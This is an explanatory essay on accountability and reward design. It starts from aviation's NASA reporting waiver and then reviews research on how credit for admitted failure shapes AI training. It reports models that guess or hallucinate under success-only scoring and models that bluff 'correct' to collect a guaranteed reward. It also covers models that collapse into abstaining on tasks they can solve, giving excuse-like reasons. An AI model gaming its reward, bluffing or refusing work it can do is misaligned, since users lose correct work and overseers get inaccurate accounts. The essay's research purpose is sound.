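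A pilot who reports a mistake fills in a form with a strip that carries her name. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back to her and keeps no copy. The FAA has promised not to ask who filed a report, and federal regulations bar it from using the report against her. But it may hear about the same mistake from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. In that case, the strip is her proof that she reported it, and she can ask the FAA to waive the penalty. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions, all of which she must meet:

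- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offense, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
- No FAA enforcement action has found that she committed a violation in the five years before the occurrence.
- She proves that she completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

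A pilot who misdials her altitude and climbs 400 feet too high could qualify, but one who flies low over a friend's house to wave could not. AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, written by lawyers for the pilots' association, singles out the first condition. That condition can be hard to apply because a pilot may deliberately keep going into worsening weather without meaning to break any rule.

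The waiver spares her a fine and the suspension of her license, but the FAA can still formally find that she broke the rules. That finding disqualifies her from another waiver for five years. If her report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with her name on it.

There are two protections here. The first keeps the FAA from using the report as evidence, and Reynard called it essential. The second waives the penalty, and he thought a reporting system might succeed without it.

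The history gives some support to both protections. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes an earlier FAA program on near collisions that also offered immunity. When the FAA withdrew the immunity, reports fell so sharply that it abandoned the program. When NASA took over the newer program, reports rose about tenfold. But this account comes largely from aviation groups that were defending the waiver before Congress. NASA's takeover also changed who read the reports, so the rise doesn't show how much the waiver contributed.

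The original waiver was much broader. One report protected everyone involved in an incident, no matter how many violations they had already committed. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, complained in 1979 that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots over two years, while the agency had completed 324. He said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. A congressman replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about them in time.

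Bond wanted to abolish the waiver. Under the compromise that took effect in July 1979, it protected only the person who filed the report, and a past violation could rule it out. Annual reports still rose from about 3,000 to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives an average of 11,000 a *month* for 2025. The narrower waiver probably didn't cause the increase, since air traffic grew over those decades and filing became easier, but people evidently didn't need complete immunity to keep reporting.

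The system has also produced the candor its designers wanted. By about 1995, it had received over 297,000 reports, and more than 70% of them involved human error. Some reports led to quick fixes. Eisenbraun describes two pilots whom Las Vegas controllers had sent toward high ground while flying at 3,500 feet, when the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The FAA changed the procedure after the pilots reported it.

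However, the exclusion for accidents makes the waiver depend partly on luck, which Marx's scheme is meant to avoid. Two pilots can make the same slip, and only the one who doesn't have an accident keeps the protection. The five-year rule also gives people who have recently broken a rule less incentive to report, and the FAA may have the most to learn from them.

The reports also can't show whether flying is getting safer. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* notes that the agency doesn't verify them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a similar program for business aviation, judged its own data useful for seeing where risks are concentrated but not for measuring how much those risks have changed (ACSF mid-year review, 2026).

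The waiver doesn't make anyone fly well, so aviation also relies on training, licensing, enforcement and independent records. Many airlines routinely analyze data recorded during flights, and a US Department of Transportation (DOT) rule bars the FAA from using data from approved programs for enforcement, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. An airline can therefore spot a steep descent that nobody reported, which lowers *u*, while its pilots have less to fear from the recording.

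### Judging the work or the result

Organizations can also hold people accountable for how they went about the work (process accountability) rather than for their results (outcome accountability). A manager who uses process accountability tries to reward effort directly, so she has less need to punish failure.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999) reviews the psychological research and finds that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone well informed whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reached their judgment than in the result. People who already know what the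 audience thinks tend to tell it what it wants to hear, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did.

How people expect to be judged can affect whether they admit a failure. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) told people that an investment they had chosen was doing badly, then let them decide how much more to put in. Those who expected to answer for their decision process committed less to the losing choice than those who expected to answer for the outcome. Similarly, an engineer whose boss will ask only whether the bridge design worked has a reason to keep patching it, but he can defend dropping it if she will ask how he decided.

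Later tests have been less favorable to process accountability. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga (2011) found that it led to better judgments than outcome accountability when people could simply add up several clues, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on another. People who have to explain their reasoning may work through the clues more analytically, which doesn't help when the answer depends on recognizing a whole pattern.

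*Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of these tests, a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be judged on their process (how they reached their forecasts), their accuracy, both or neither. Those judged on accuracy made better forecasts than those judged on process, and the gap grew over time. But judging people on process led them to share more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged on process alone and shared knowledge better than those judged on accuracy alone.

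This is encouraging for anyone who wants both candor and high standards, but forecasting is an unusually easy case. Everyone eventually learns whether the forecast event happened, so a forecaster can't pass off a wrong forecast as a right one. In many other jobs people can present a failure as a success, and outcome accountability gives them a reason to. Under process accountability, people can fake the process instead, as some did by buying mouse jigglers to look busy.

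## What does an AI agent learn when an admitted failure earns credit?

Developers often give AI models points only for success. This is a very strict form of outcome accountability, under which an honest "I couldn't do this" scores no better than a mistake.

### When only success pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared this kind of scoring to an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with no idea should still guess, because a guess might earn the point and can't lower the score. They proved that under such grading, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever it believes about the right answer. They also found that nine of ten popular AI benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a model writes a software fix and scores only if the fix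 passes the tests.

Ranking models by accuracy favors guessing too. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on a set of factual questions. The o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The gpt-5-thinking-mini model got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

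In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what success-only scoring does during training. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. In one version, a right answer scored +1 and everything else, including "I don't know", scored −1. The model soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

This happened because the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. An admission scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, so training never makes it more likely. If a group contains one admission and one wrong answer, training favors neither. If the group also contains a right answer, the admission scores below average and becomes less likely.

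Another version scored an admission 0, between a wrong answer and a right one. The model trained this way abstained on 24% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 39.5% under the two-level reward to 19.4%, while right answers fell only from 60.3% to 56.6%. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model with the two-level reward got nearly all of them wrong.

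### The break-even point

How much credit an admission should earn depends on when the developer wants the agent to try. Suppose a success scores 1, an error scores 0 and an admitted failure scores *c*. If the agent's chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

on average, so the agent should attempt the task when *p* is greater than *c* and admit defeat when it is smaller.

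Many developers use an error penalty instead. A success still scores 1, but abstaining scores 0 and an error costs λ points. An attempt is then worth *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is above zero when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. The agent should answer if it is more than 50% sure when λ = 1, or more than 90% sure when λ = 9.

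The two schemes lead to the same decisions when *c* = λ / (1 + λ), because adding the same amount to every reward, or rescaling them all, doesn't change which option is best. For example, adding 1 to rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and then halving the results gives 1, 0.5 and 0.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping a right answer at +1 and a wrong one at −1. If the reward for "I don't know" is *a*, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when the chance of being right is (1 + *a*) / 2.

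| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as an error) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first bit of credit for admitting failure removed about 13 wrong answers per 100 questions and fewer than 3 right ones. The last increase in credit removed 6 right answers and fewer than 4 wrong ones.

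A model in training doesn't calculate any of this, so it might not follow the rule. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether models follow it by training them on both sides of the break-even point in seven settings. In one setting, a model could collect a guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know" to grade-school math problems. When attempts earned more on average than the guaranteed reward at the start of training, no model stopped making them in any setting. Some models kept trying even when attempts earned slightly less at first, because they got better at the task soon enough.

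An agent on a long task can apply the rule again as its chance of success changes. Suppose *c* is 0.3 and the agent starts on a bug with a 0.5 chance of fixing it. If it finds after an hour that the chance has dropped to 0.2, it should stop. The method in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) works this way, giving a model a fixed reward for stopping at any point in its reasoning. Raising or lowering that reward changes how often the model abstains.

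### A hundred tasks

A hypothetical agent has 100 tasks. Its chance of success is 0.9 on 40 of them, 0.5 on another 40 and 0.05 on the last 20. It knows these chances but can't check its work before handing it in.

| Credit for an admission (*c*) | Tasks attempted | Completed | Errors | Admitted failures | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 57 | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 56 | 24 | 20 | 62 |
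| 0.6 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 72 |

With no credit, the agent attempts everything and completes 36 + 20 + 1 = 57 tasks. With a credit of 0.3, it gives up on the 20 nearly hopeless tasks, which prevents 19 errors and loses one completed task. At 0.6, it also gives up on the middling tasks, which prevents 20 more errors but loses 20 more completed tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Someone who can spot a bad draft at a glance would rather have the 20 finished tasks, but a hospital pharmacy would probably rather avoid the 20 errors.

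The expected reward rises from 57 to 62 to 72 while the agent completes less and less. A developer who watched only the reward would think the agent was improving, but the rise comes entirely from how the developer wrote the scoring rule. Error penalties of about 0.43 and 1.5 give the same break-even points, but under them the same behavior scores 57, then 46, then 30.

The result changes if the agent can check its own work, for instance by running reliable tests on its code. It can then try first and admit the failure afterwards, which earns *p* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average. That is more than *c* whenever the agent has any chance at all. With *c* at 0.6, it would attempt all 100 tasks, complete 57, admit 43 failures and make no errors. But attempts use computing time, and if each costs *k* points, the agent should try only when

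*p*(1 − *c*) > *k*

With *k* at 0.05, an agent that gets 0.6 for an admission should try any task with a chance of success above 0.125. If it gets 0.9, it should try only tasks with a chance of at least 0.5. Generous credit therefore makes the small effort of trying matter more, much as it did for the employee in the payment example.

### Less to gain from getting better

A high credit also reduces the reward an agent gains by becoming more capable. Suppose more training would raise its chance of success on the 40 middling tasks from 0.5 to 0.7. With *c* at 0 or 0.3, its expected reward would rise by 8 points. With *c* at 0.6, it would rise by only 4, because the agent already gets 0.6 for giving up on each of those tasks. Yet the agent would now attempt them and complete 64 tasks in total instead of 36, so the rise in reward would greatly understate the improvement.

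The same happens with the hardest tasks, where raising the agent's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.25 is worth 4 points when *c* is 0 and nothing when *c* is 0.3. A perfect agent would score 100 under any of these rules, so the most the agent can gain by improving is 43 points when *c* is 0, 38 when it is 0.3 and 28 when it is 0.6.

An error penalty removes part of this problem. A success is always worth one point more than abstaining, and at λ = 1.5 the improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 10 points. But all 10 come from the improvement above the break-even point of 0.6. Progress below the break-even point earns nothing under either scheme, and an agent that never attempts a kind of task gets no graded attempts to learn from.

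### What harsher penalties did

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained small models with a range of error penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. On logic puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies, the model trained with no penalty got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. The model trained with a penalty of λ = 1 got less than 2% wrong, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

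They repeated the experiment with a larger model and 2,538 competition math problems. They also checked how often the model trained without a penalty correctly answered the problems that each model usually abstained on.

| Error penalty (λ) | Break-even chance | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | No-penalty model's success on the abandoned problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
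| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75.2% |

The pattern is the same as in the 100-task example. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and lost almost no right ones. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 prevented about 2.5 more wrong answers per 100 problems but lost 19 right ones.

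The models didn't abstain at random. The no-penalty model got 88.5% of all the problems right but, as the last column shows, did much worse on the ones the others abandoned. In every row, its success rate on those problems is also below the break-even chance, so abstaining was on average the better choice under the penalty. But at λ = 10, the penalty made a 75% chance of success not worth taking, and most people would say that the model gave up on a lot of problems it could do.

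One hard puzzle with five islanders shows this clearly. The no-penalty model solved it on 40.6% of attempts and gave a wrong answer on 48.4%. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell to 7.8% and the model abstained on 70.3% of attempts. With λ = 5, it abstained every time. Abstaining was correct under Chow's rule, because 40.6% is far below the 83% threshold. But solutions to such a puzzle are easy to check, and five independent attempts at 40.6% would produce at least one right answer about 93% of the time. A user who can check the answers therefore gains nothing from the model's abstaining and loses a likely solution.

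In other cases, giving up was a mistake even by the rule. The no-penalty model solved one seven-person puzzle every time, but the model with λ = 10 gave up on it in 71.9% of attempts. In one of those attempts, it followed the same reasoning as the no-penalty model until one step before the solution, then wrote that it was stuck.

With λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle. The break-even rule can't explain this, because it favors answering when the chance of being right is above 95%, and the model with λ = 10 had been right more than 99% of the time when it answered. This is an abstention collapse, where training ends with a model that abstains on nearly everything, including tasks it can solve. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also found that simply optimizing the expected reward can be brittle. The model with λ = 10 nearly collapsed too. Partway through training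 it was abstaining on 97% of the *easy* puzzles, but by the end that had fallen to about 10%.

A model that abstains on almost everything hasn't always collapsed in this sense. In a third experiment, on medical exam questions, the model with λ = 10 abstained 99.6% of the time, but it was not good enough to meet the standard. The penalty requires 91% accuracy, and even the most selective of the models that still answered a fair number of questions was right on only 87% of those it answered.

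It would be more convenient to train one model and tell it how heavily an error is penalized. Kalai and colleagues proposed something similar for tests, with instructions stating how confident a model should be before answering. But when Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time about penalties of up to 100 points, most hardly changed their behavior. On a set of 1,273 medical questions, none of the 11 ever abstained. One model reasoned that the safest reply to an ambiguous math problem was "I don't know", then gave a wrong answer anyway. GPT-4o did adjust on very hard science questions, abstaining on 21% of them instead of 5%. Training a single model with different stated penalties didn't help much either. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

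### What the grader has to know

All of this assumes that the grader judges attempts correctly. Suppose it accepts a share *u* of wrong answers. An attempt is then worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*u*, and the break-even chance falls to

(*c* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

If *c* is 0.3 and *u* is 0.2, the agent should attempt any task with a chance of success above 0.125. If *u* is higher than *c*, it should never admit a failure.

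In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), models earned a credit of 0.85 for answering "I don't know". When the grader had an answer key, one model abstained on 38% of the questions and got 16% wrong. When the grader was another language model with no answer key, the same model abstained on only 17% and got 33% wrong. These figures come from one or two training runs each, and the difference almost disappeared with one combination of model and grader.

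A grader that rejects right answers has the opposite effect. If it rejects half of them, an attempt earns only half of *p* on average, so with *c* at 0.5, even an answer that is certain to be right earns no more than giving up. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule, the model being trained abstained on the vast majority of questions. A likely reason is that the rule rejected right answers that were worded unexpectedly.

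An admission of failure is harder to grade than an attempted answer, because the grader has no answer to check. If every admission earns the same credit, an agent that gives up on a task it could have done earns as much as one that could not have done it. To reward the two cases differently, the grader needs to know how likely an attempt was to succeed.

The agent's explanation is little help in judging whether it was right to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 of their models' abstentions and found that 59% cited time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long." Only 14% described reasoning that had reached a real impasse. The explanations were similar whether the model was avoiding an error or giving up on a puzzle that a less cautious model often solved. Rewarding convincing excuses would probably train the agent to write more of them.

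One solution is to include tasks that the developer knows are impossible, so the grader can be sure that an admission of failure is warranted. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gives a full point for abstaining on questions that lack information needed to answer them. But this doesn't address the harder cases, where a task is possible but may be beyond this agent.

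For those, the grader can look at the agent's other attempts at the same task. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates *p̂*, the share of answered attempts that were correct, and adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the training signal for each admission. Suppose the model tries a question eight times, abstaining twice, answering correctly once and answering wrongly five times. Then *p̂* is 1/6 and each admission gains 0.67. With five right answers and one wrong one, each admission would lose 0.67. This method needs no extra attempts, since training already collects several. But if the model abstains all eight times, *p̂* can't be estimated, and that is when the developer most needs it. The gain over a fixed reward was also modest, with better abstention on 17 of 31 sets of questions after a single training run.

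A handful of attempts gives only a rough estimate of the agent's chance of success. If four out of eight succeed, the true chance could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.84, so a grader with *c* at 0.6 can't determine whether the agent should have tried. Before training, Wei and colleagues had the model answer each question 256 times and marked a question as beyond its knowledge if every answer was wrong. Giving extra reward for abstaining on those questions produced slightly worse results than the plain three-level reward. The researchers suspect the labels went out of date as the model learned.

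A developer can also check whether an agent was right to give up by forcing it to try. In a test reported in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), researchers blocked a trained model from abstaining. It failed 86% of the tasks it would have abandoned, compared with 58% of all tasks, so it had mostly been giving up on the right ones. Still, it solved about one in seven of the tasks it would have abandoned. On a set of programming problems, 99% of the forced answers failed, but the model failed 85% of those problems overall, so giving up at random would also have been right most of the time. Forcing an answer costs little when the task is a short question. When the task is a day of software work, the developer has to pay for the whole day's work to find out whether giving up was justified.

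## Why can training end with an agent that gives up on tasks it can do?

One of the models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained abstained on every logic puzzle, including easy ones where, by the break-even rule, answering would have earned a higher score. The scoring rule only ranks behaviors. Training has to find the best one by making small changes to the model's current behavior, and it can get stuck at a worse one.

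### Learning by comparison

Most of the experiments on this problem use policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's score with a baseline. The training makes attempts slightly more likely if they score above the baseline and less likely if they score below it. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular version that Wei and colleagues used, the baseline is the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a success scores 1, an error 0 and giving up 0.4. The table shows how far each kind of attempt scores above or below its group's average.

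| Eight attempts at one task | Average | Success | Giving up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 3 surrenders, 4 errors | 0.275 | +0.725 | +0.125 | −0.275 |
| 3 surrenders, 5 errors | 0.15 | – | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| 5 successes, 2 surrenders, 1 error | 0.725 | +0.275 | −0.325 | −0.725 |
| 8 surrenders | 0.4 | – | 0 | – |

While successes are rare, giving up scores above the average, so training makes it more common. Once the agent succeeds often, giving up scores below the average, so training makes it rarer. In the last row there is nothing to compare, so the agent learns nothing. The result can therefore depend on whether the agent gets good at the task before it stops attempting it. Similarly, a trainee surgeon who passes every difficult case to a colleague makes no mistakes but never learns the operation.

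### A maze that was always solvable

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* tested this with a small neural network in mazes on a 15-by-15 grid. The network scored 1 for reaching the goal, *c* for retreating to a safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time after 50 steps. A clear passage led to the safe square, so retreating was much easier than reaching the goal. But the network always had enough time to reach the goal if it found the way, so a perfect agent would never retreat when *c* was below 1.

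The researchers gave the network a little practice at both kinds of route. They then trained it with GRPO and with a close relative called RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. With *c* at 0.4, both versions led to an agent that retreated every time, within a few steps of training. The researchers then tried other values of *c* with RLOO:

| Credit for retreating (*c*) | What the agent learned |
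|---|---|
| 0.1 | It stopped retreating and made many errors |
| 0.2 | It sometimes reached the goal but mostly retreated, and soon stopped improving |
| 0.3 or more | It always retreated |

The middle value was close to the network's success rate at the start of training. Under the break-even rule, an agent that reaches the goal about a fifth of the time should retreat if retreating gives a reward of 0.4. Training taught the agent to retreat, which was the right choice at its early success rate, so the agent didn't get better at reaching the goal.

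Language models have also learned to give up on tasks they could do. Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was trained on math problems with a credit of 0.4 for answering "I don't know". It ended up abstaining on every training problem. When trained by a different method with the same credit, it got 21% right and abstained on 58%, so it was able to solve some of the problems. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to play Minesweeper, where it earned 0.5 for surviving to the end without clearing the board. After training with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method, it never hit a mine and never won. A version trained by another method, with no reward for playing safe, cleared 67% of its boards and hit a mine on 17%.

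An obvious fix is to keep the credit for abstaining below the model's current success rate and raise it as the model improves. On math problems, this led to too little abstaining. The 4-billion-parameter model abstained about 30% of the time for a while, then abruptly began attempting almost every problem. By the end, about 57% of its attempts were wrong.

### Why the agent gets stuck

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out why a model that has stopped answering finds it so hard to start again. Let σ be the answer rate, the probability that the model answers a question instead of abstaining. Training adjusts σ indirectly, through an internal number *v* that the model converts into a probability:

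σ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*))

A small change in *v* changes σ in proportion to the slope of this curve, which is σ(1 − σ). With an error penalty of λ, the average push on *v* from a question that the model gets right with probability *p* is

σ(1 − σ) × [*p* − λ(1 − *p*)]

The part in square brackets is the average score for answering. It can be large and positive, but the factor in front shrinks as answering becomes rare.

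| Answer rate (σ) | σ(1 − σ) | Chance that a group of eight attempts contains an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

The push is about 25 times weaker at an answer rate of 0.01 than at 0.5. In practice, this is because about 92% of groups at 0.01 consist entirely of abstentions (last column), and the model learns nothing from them.

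Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. One might expect it to work like a spring that pulls harder the further the model strays. Che and colleagues showed that its pull on the decision to answer is

β × σ(1 − σ) × (*v*₀ − *v*)

where *v*₀ is the starting value of *v* and β sets the strength of the penalty. The same shrinking factor appears here. Suppose a model starts by answering 88% of the time, which makes *v*₀ equal to 2. At an answer rate of 0.5, *v* has moved 2 units from its starting value. At 0.01 it has moved 6.6 units, more than three times as far, but the penalty pulls only about an eighth as hard.

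A bonus for varied behavior, another common safeguard, also contains the factor. This fits the maze results, where the researchers tried bonuses of several sizes and the agent's success rate fell to zero with all of them.

### What starts the collapse

The fading push explains why a model gets stuck, but not why it moves toward total abstention. If a question is worth answering, the push from that question still favors answering, however weak it is. Che and colleagues identified three conditions for collapse:

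- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer different questions with shared parameters that can only partly tell the questions apart, so a push from one question affects the others.
- Abstaining is an action the model chooses during training, and not a cutoff that someone later applies to its stated confidence.

In the simplified models they analyzed, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

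One of their simulations shows how the conditions combine. Half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0. Answering an easy question therefore earns 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 3.6 = −3.4. The best model would answer only the easy questions and average about 0.23. But the push to abstain on the hard questions is more than seven times stronger than the push to answer the easy ones, and it carries over to the easy ones through the shared parameters. The simulated model ended up answering nothing, even when it had a strong signal of which questions were easy. When an error lost only 1 point, answering everything would have earned 0.1 on average, and the model didn't stop answering altogether.

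During a collapse, the average reward goes up. If this model answers both kinds of question equally often, it scores −1.475σ on average:

| Answer rate (σ) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −1.48 | −0.74 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

The score climbs quickly and then levels off just below zero, much as it would in a successful training run. Plotting the answer rate as well would reveal the problem.

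### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on a mix of trivia questions that the model usually got right and ones it usually got wrong. The model's first word had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that it would answer. They tracked this probability on 500 questions that the model was good at but had not seen in training.

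In all three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability that the model would answer those questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and was below 0.0001 by step 8,000. But when the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

In three control runs, the researchers changed only one thing: they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000. So in the collapsed runs, the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones, as the second condition implies. At the end of those runs, the measured push from the reward was zero, and the pull from the drift penalty was almost zero.

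The 7-billion-parameter model was more cautious from the start. When it had the option to refuse, it answered only about half of the questions it was able to answer. It also collapsed by step 10, and its answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps before recovering. By the end, the median was back to 1.0, but the average was only 0.65 because the model still refused some questions. A collapse can therefore reverse itself, but few developers would pay for 6,000 more steps of training to find out whether it will. This was a single run, so nobody knows how typical the recovery is.

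The researchers chose their mix of questions to meet the first condition, which ordinary training data may not meet. Wei and colleagues probably avoided a collapse because their model, even when it answered everything, was right more often than it needed to be to break even. But the condition isn't rare. Che and colleagues point out that at least 33 leading models, out of a little over 36 on a 2025 leaderboard for difficult factual questions, had negative scores when each error subtracted 1 point.

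### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used the same rewards as Wei and colleagues on factual questions that their models found harder. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got 23.0% of them right and abstained on 32.5%. After training, it got 11.9% right and abstained on 83.0%. The same model got 37.0% right when trained with a reward for success only, so it could have learned to answer about three times as many questions correctly. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in smaller batches of 64, it soon abstained on everything and stopped learning.

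They examined the groups of attempts and found a pattern they call the abstention trap. Most of the groups from which a model could learn whether to abstain contained only errors and abstentions. An abstention always scores above the average in such a group, as in the second row of the first table, so training favors abstaining before the model has had much chance to find right answers.

Standard GRPO makes the trap worse because, after subtracting the group's average, it divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. In a group with two abstentions and six errors, where an error scores −1, each abstention ends up with +1.73, whether it originally scored 0.5 or −0.9. In such groups, even a very small credit for abstaining therefore reinforces it as strongly as a large one.

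This may explain a puzzling result that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different reward for abstaining. A right answer always scored 1 and a wrong one −1. When abstaining also scored −1, the model answered nearly every question. When abstaining scored −0.9, a 5% chance of being right should have been enough to justify an answer, but the share of questions answered dropped abruptly. Raising the reward further barely changed that share.

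Zhang and colleagues saw the same lack of control when they trained three models on three sets of questions, with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. The break-even chance ranged from 25% to 75%, but in eight of the nine cases the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. The models hadn't collapsed completely, since they answered between 19% and 92% of the questions, but the developer had little control over how cautious they were. Wei and colleagues got a more gradual response from the same three rewards, so models don't always stop responding to changes in the reward.

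Dividing by the standard deviation has the opposite effect once answers become very rare. If a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, a right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, however large the error penalty is. Che and colleagues note that a penalty of 9 then acts like a penalty of 1, so these groups push the model to answer when it is more than 50% sure, instead of only when it is more than 90% sure.

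### A race between giving up and getting better

Bottman and Oblomkov asked when an agent improves fast enough to escape. In most of their experiments, the easy way out is to bluff rather than give up. A model reads a Python function and labels it "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give an input that makes the function fail. A program can check that input, but no set of tests can prove a function correct, so the model gets a guaranteed reward of *b* for answering "correct", even when the function is buggy and the answer is a bluff. For answering "buggy", it gets *r* if the input makes the function fail and nothing if it doesn't.

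If the model finds a working input with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. It beats the bluff when

*pr* / *b* > 1

The same formula applies to giving up. If success earns 1 point and an admitted failure earns a credit of *c*, the ratio is *p* / *c*, where *p* is the success rate. In the experiment with grade-school math, "I don't know" always earned the credit, and the model started with a success rate of 0.70. It stopped answering when the ratio was 0.78 and kept answering when it was 0.94.

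The second result breaks the simple rule, because at a ratio of 0.94 an attempt earned slightly less than giving up. Bottman and Oblomkov explain results like this as a race between two effects of training. When the ratio is below 1, training makes attempts rarer, but it also makes the remaining attempts better, which raises *p*. The model recovers if the ratio passes 1 while the model is still making enough attempts.

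Testing this required a reward that was just as large at the start but didn't grow as the model improved. The experiment used a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with odds equal to the model's starting success rate. The task was a logic puzzle in which a 3-billion-parameter model judged whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model got a guaranteed reward for saying that the statement follows. It could get a larger one for saying that the statement doesn't follow, but only if it listed everything that does. The table shows how often the model was honest about statements that don't follow, at the end of each run.

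| *pr* / *b* at the start | Paid if a checker accepts the attempt | Paid by lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |

At a ratio of 0.95, the four runs with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. The lottery runs never recovered. Both groups started with the same average reward, so this is good evidence that the checker runs recovered because the model improved. At a ratio of 0.80, attempts stopped before the model could improve enough.

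The race is also close enough for luck to matter. Two runs at a ratio of 0.93 that differed only in their random choices looked alike for 30 steps but ended with very different results, so Bottman and Oblomkov predict only the odds. For a harder version of the puzzle at a ratio of 0.92, they recorded in advance that each run had a 4% to 13% chance of winning, and none of the three won.

They suggest that the race may also explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' model with an error penalty of 10 recovered from its near-collapse, while the one with a penalty of 20 did not.

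As with the trivia questions, the collapsed models still had the information they needed. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity that could tell which statements followed from the rules. In ten collapsed models, this classifier still ranked a true statement above a false one 92% to 99% of the time, although the models now answered that nearly all the statements followed.

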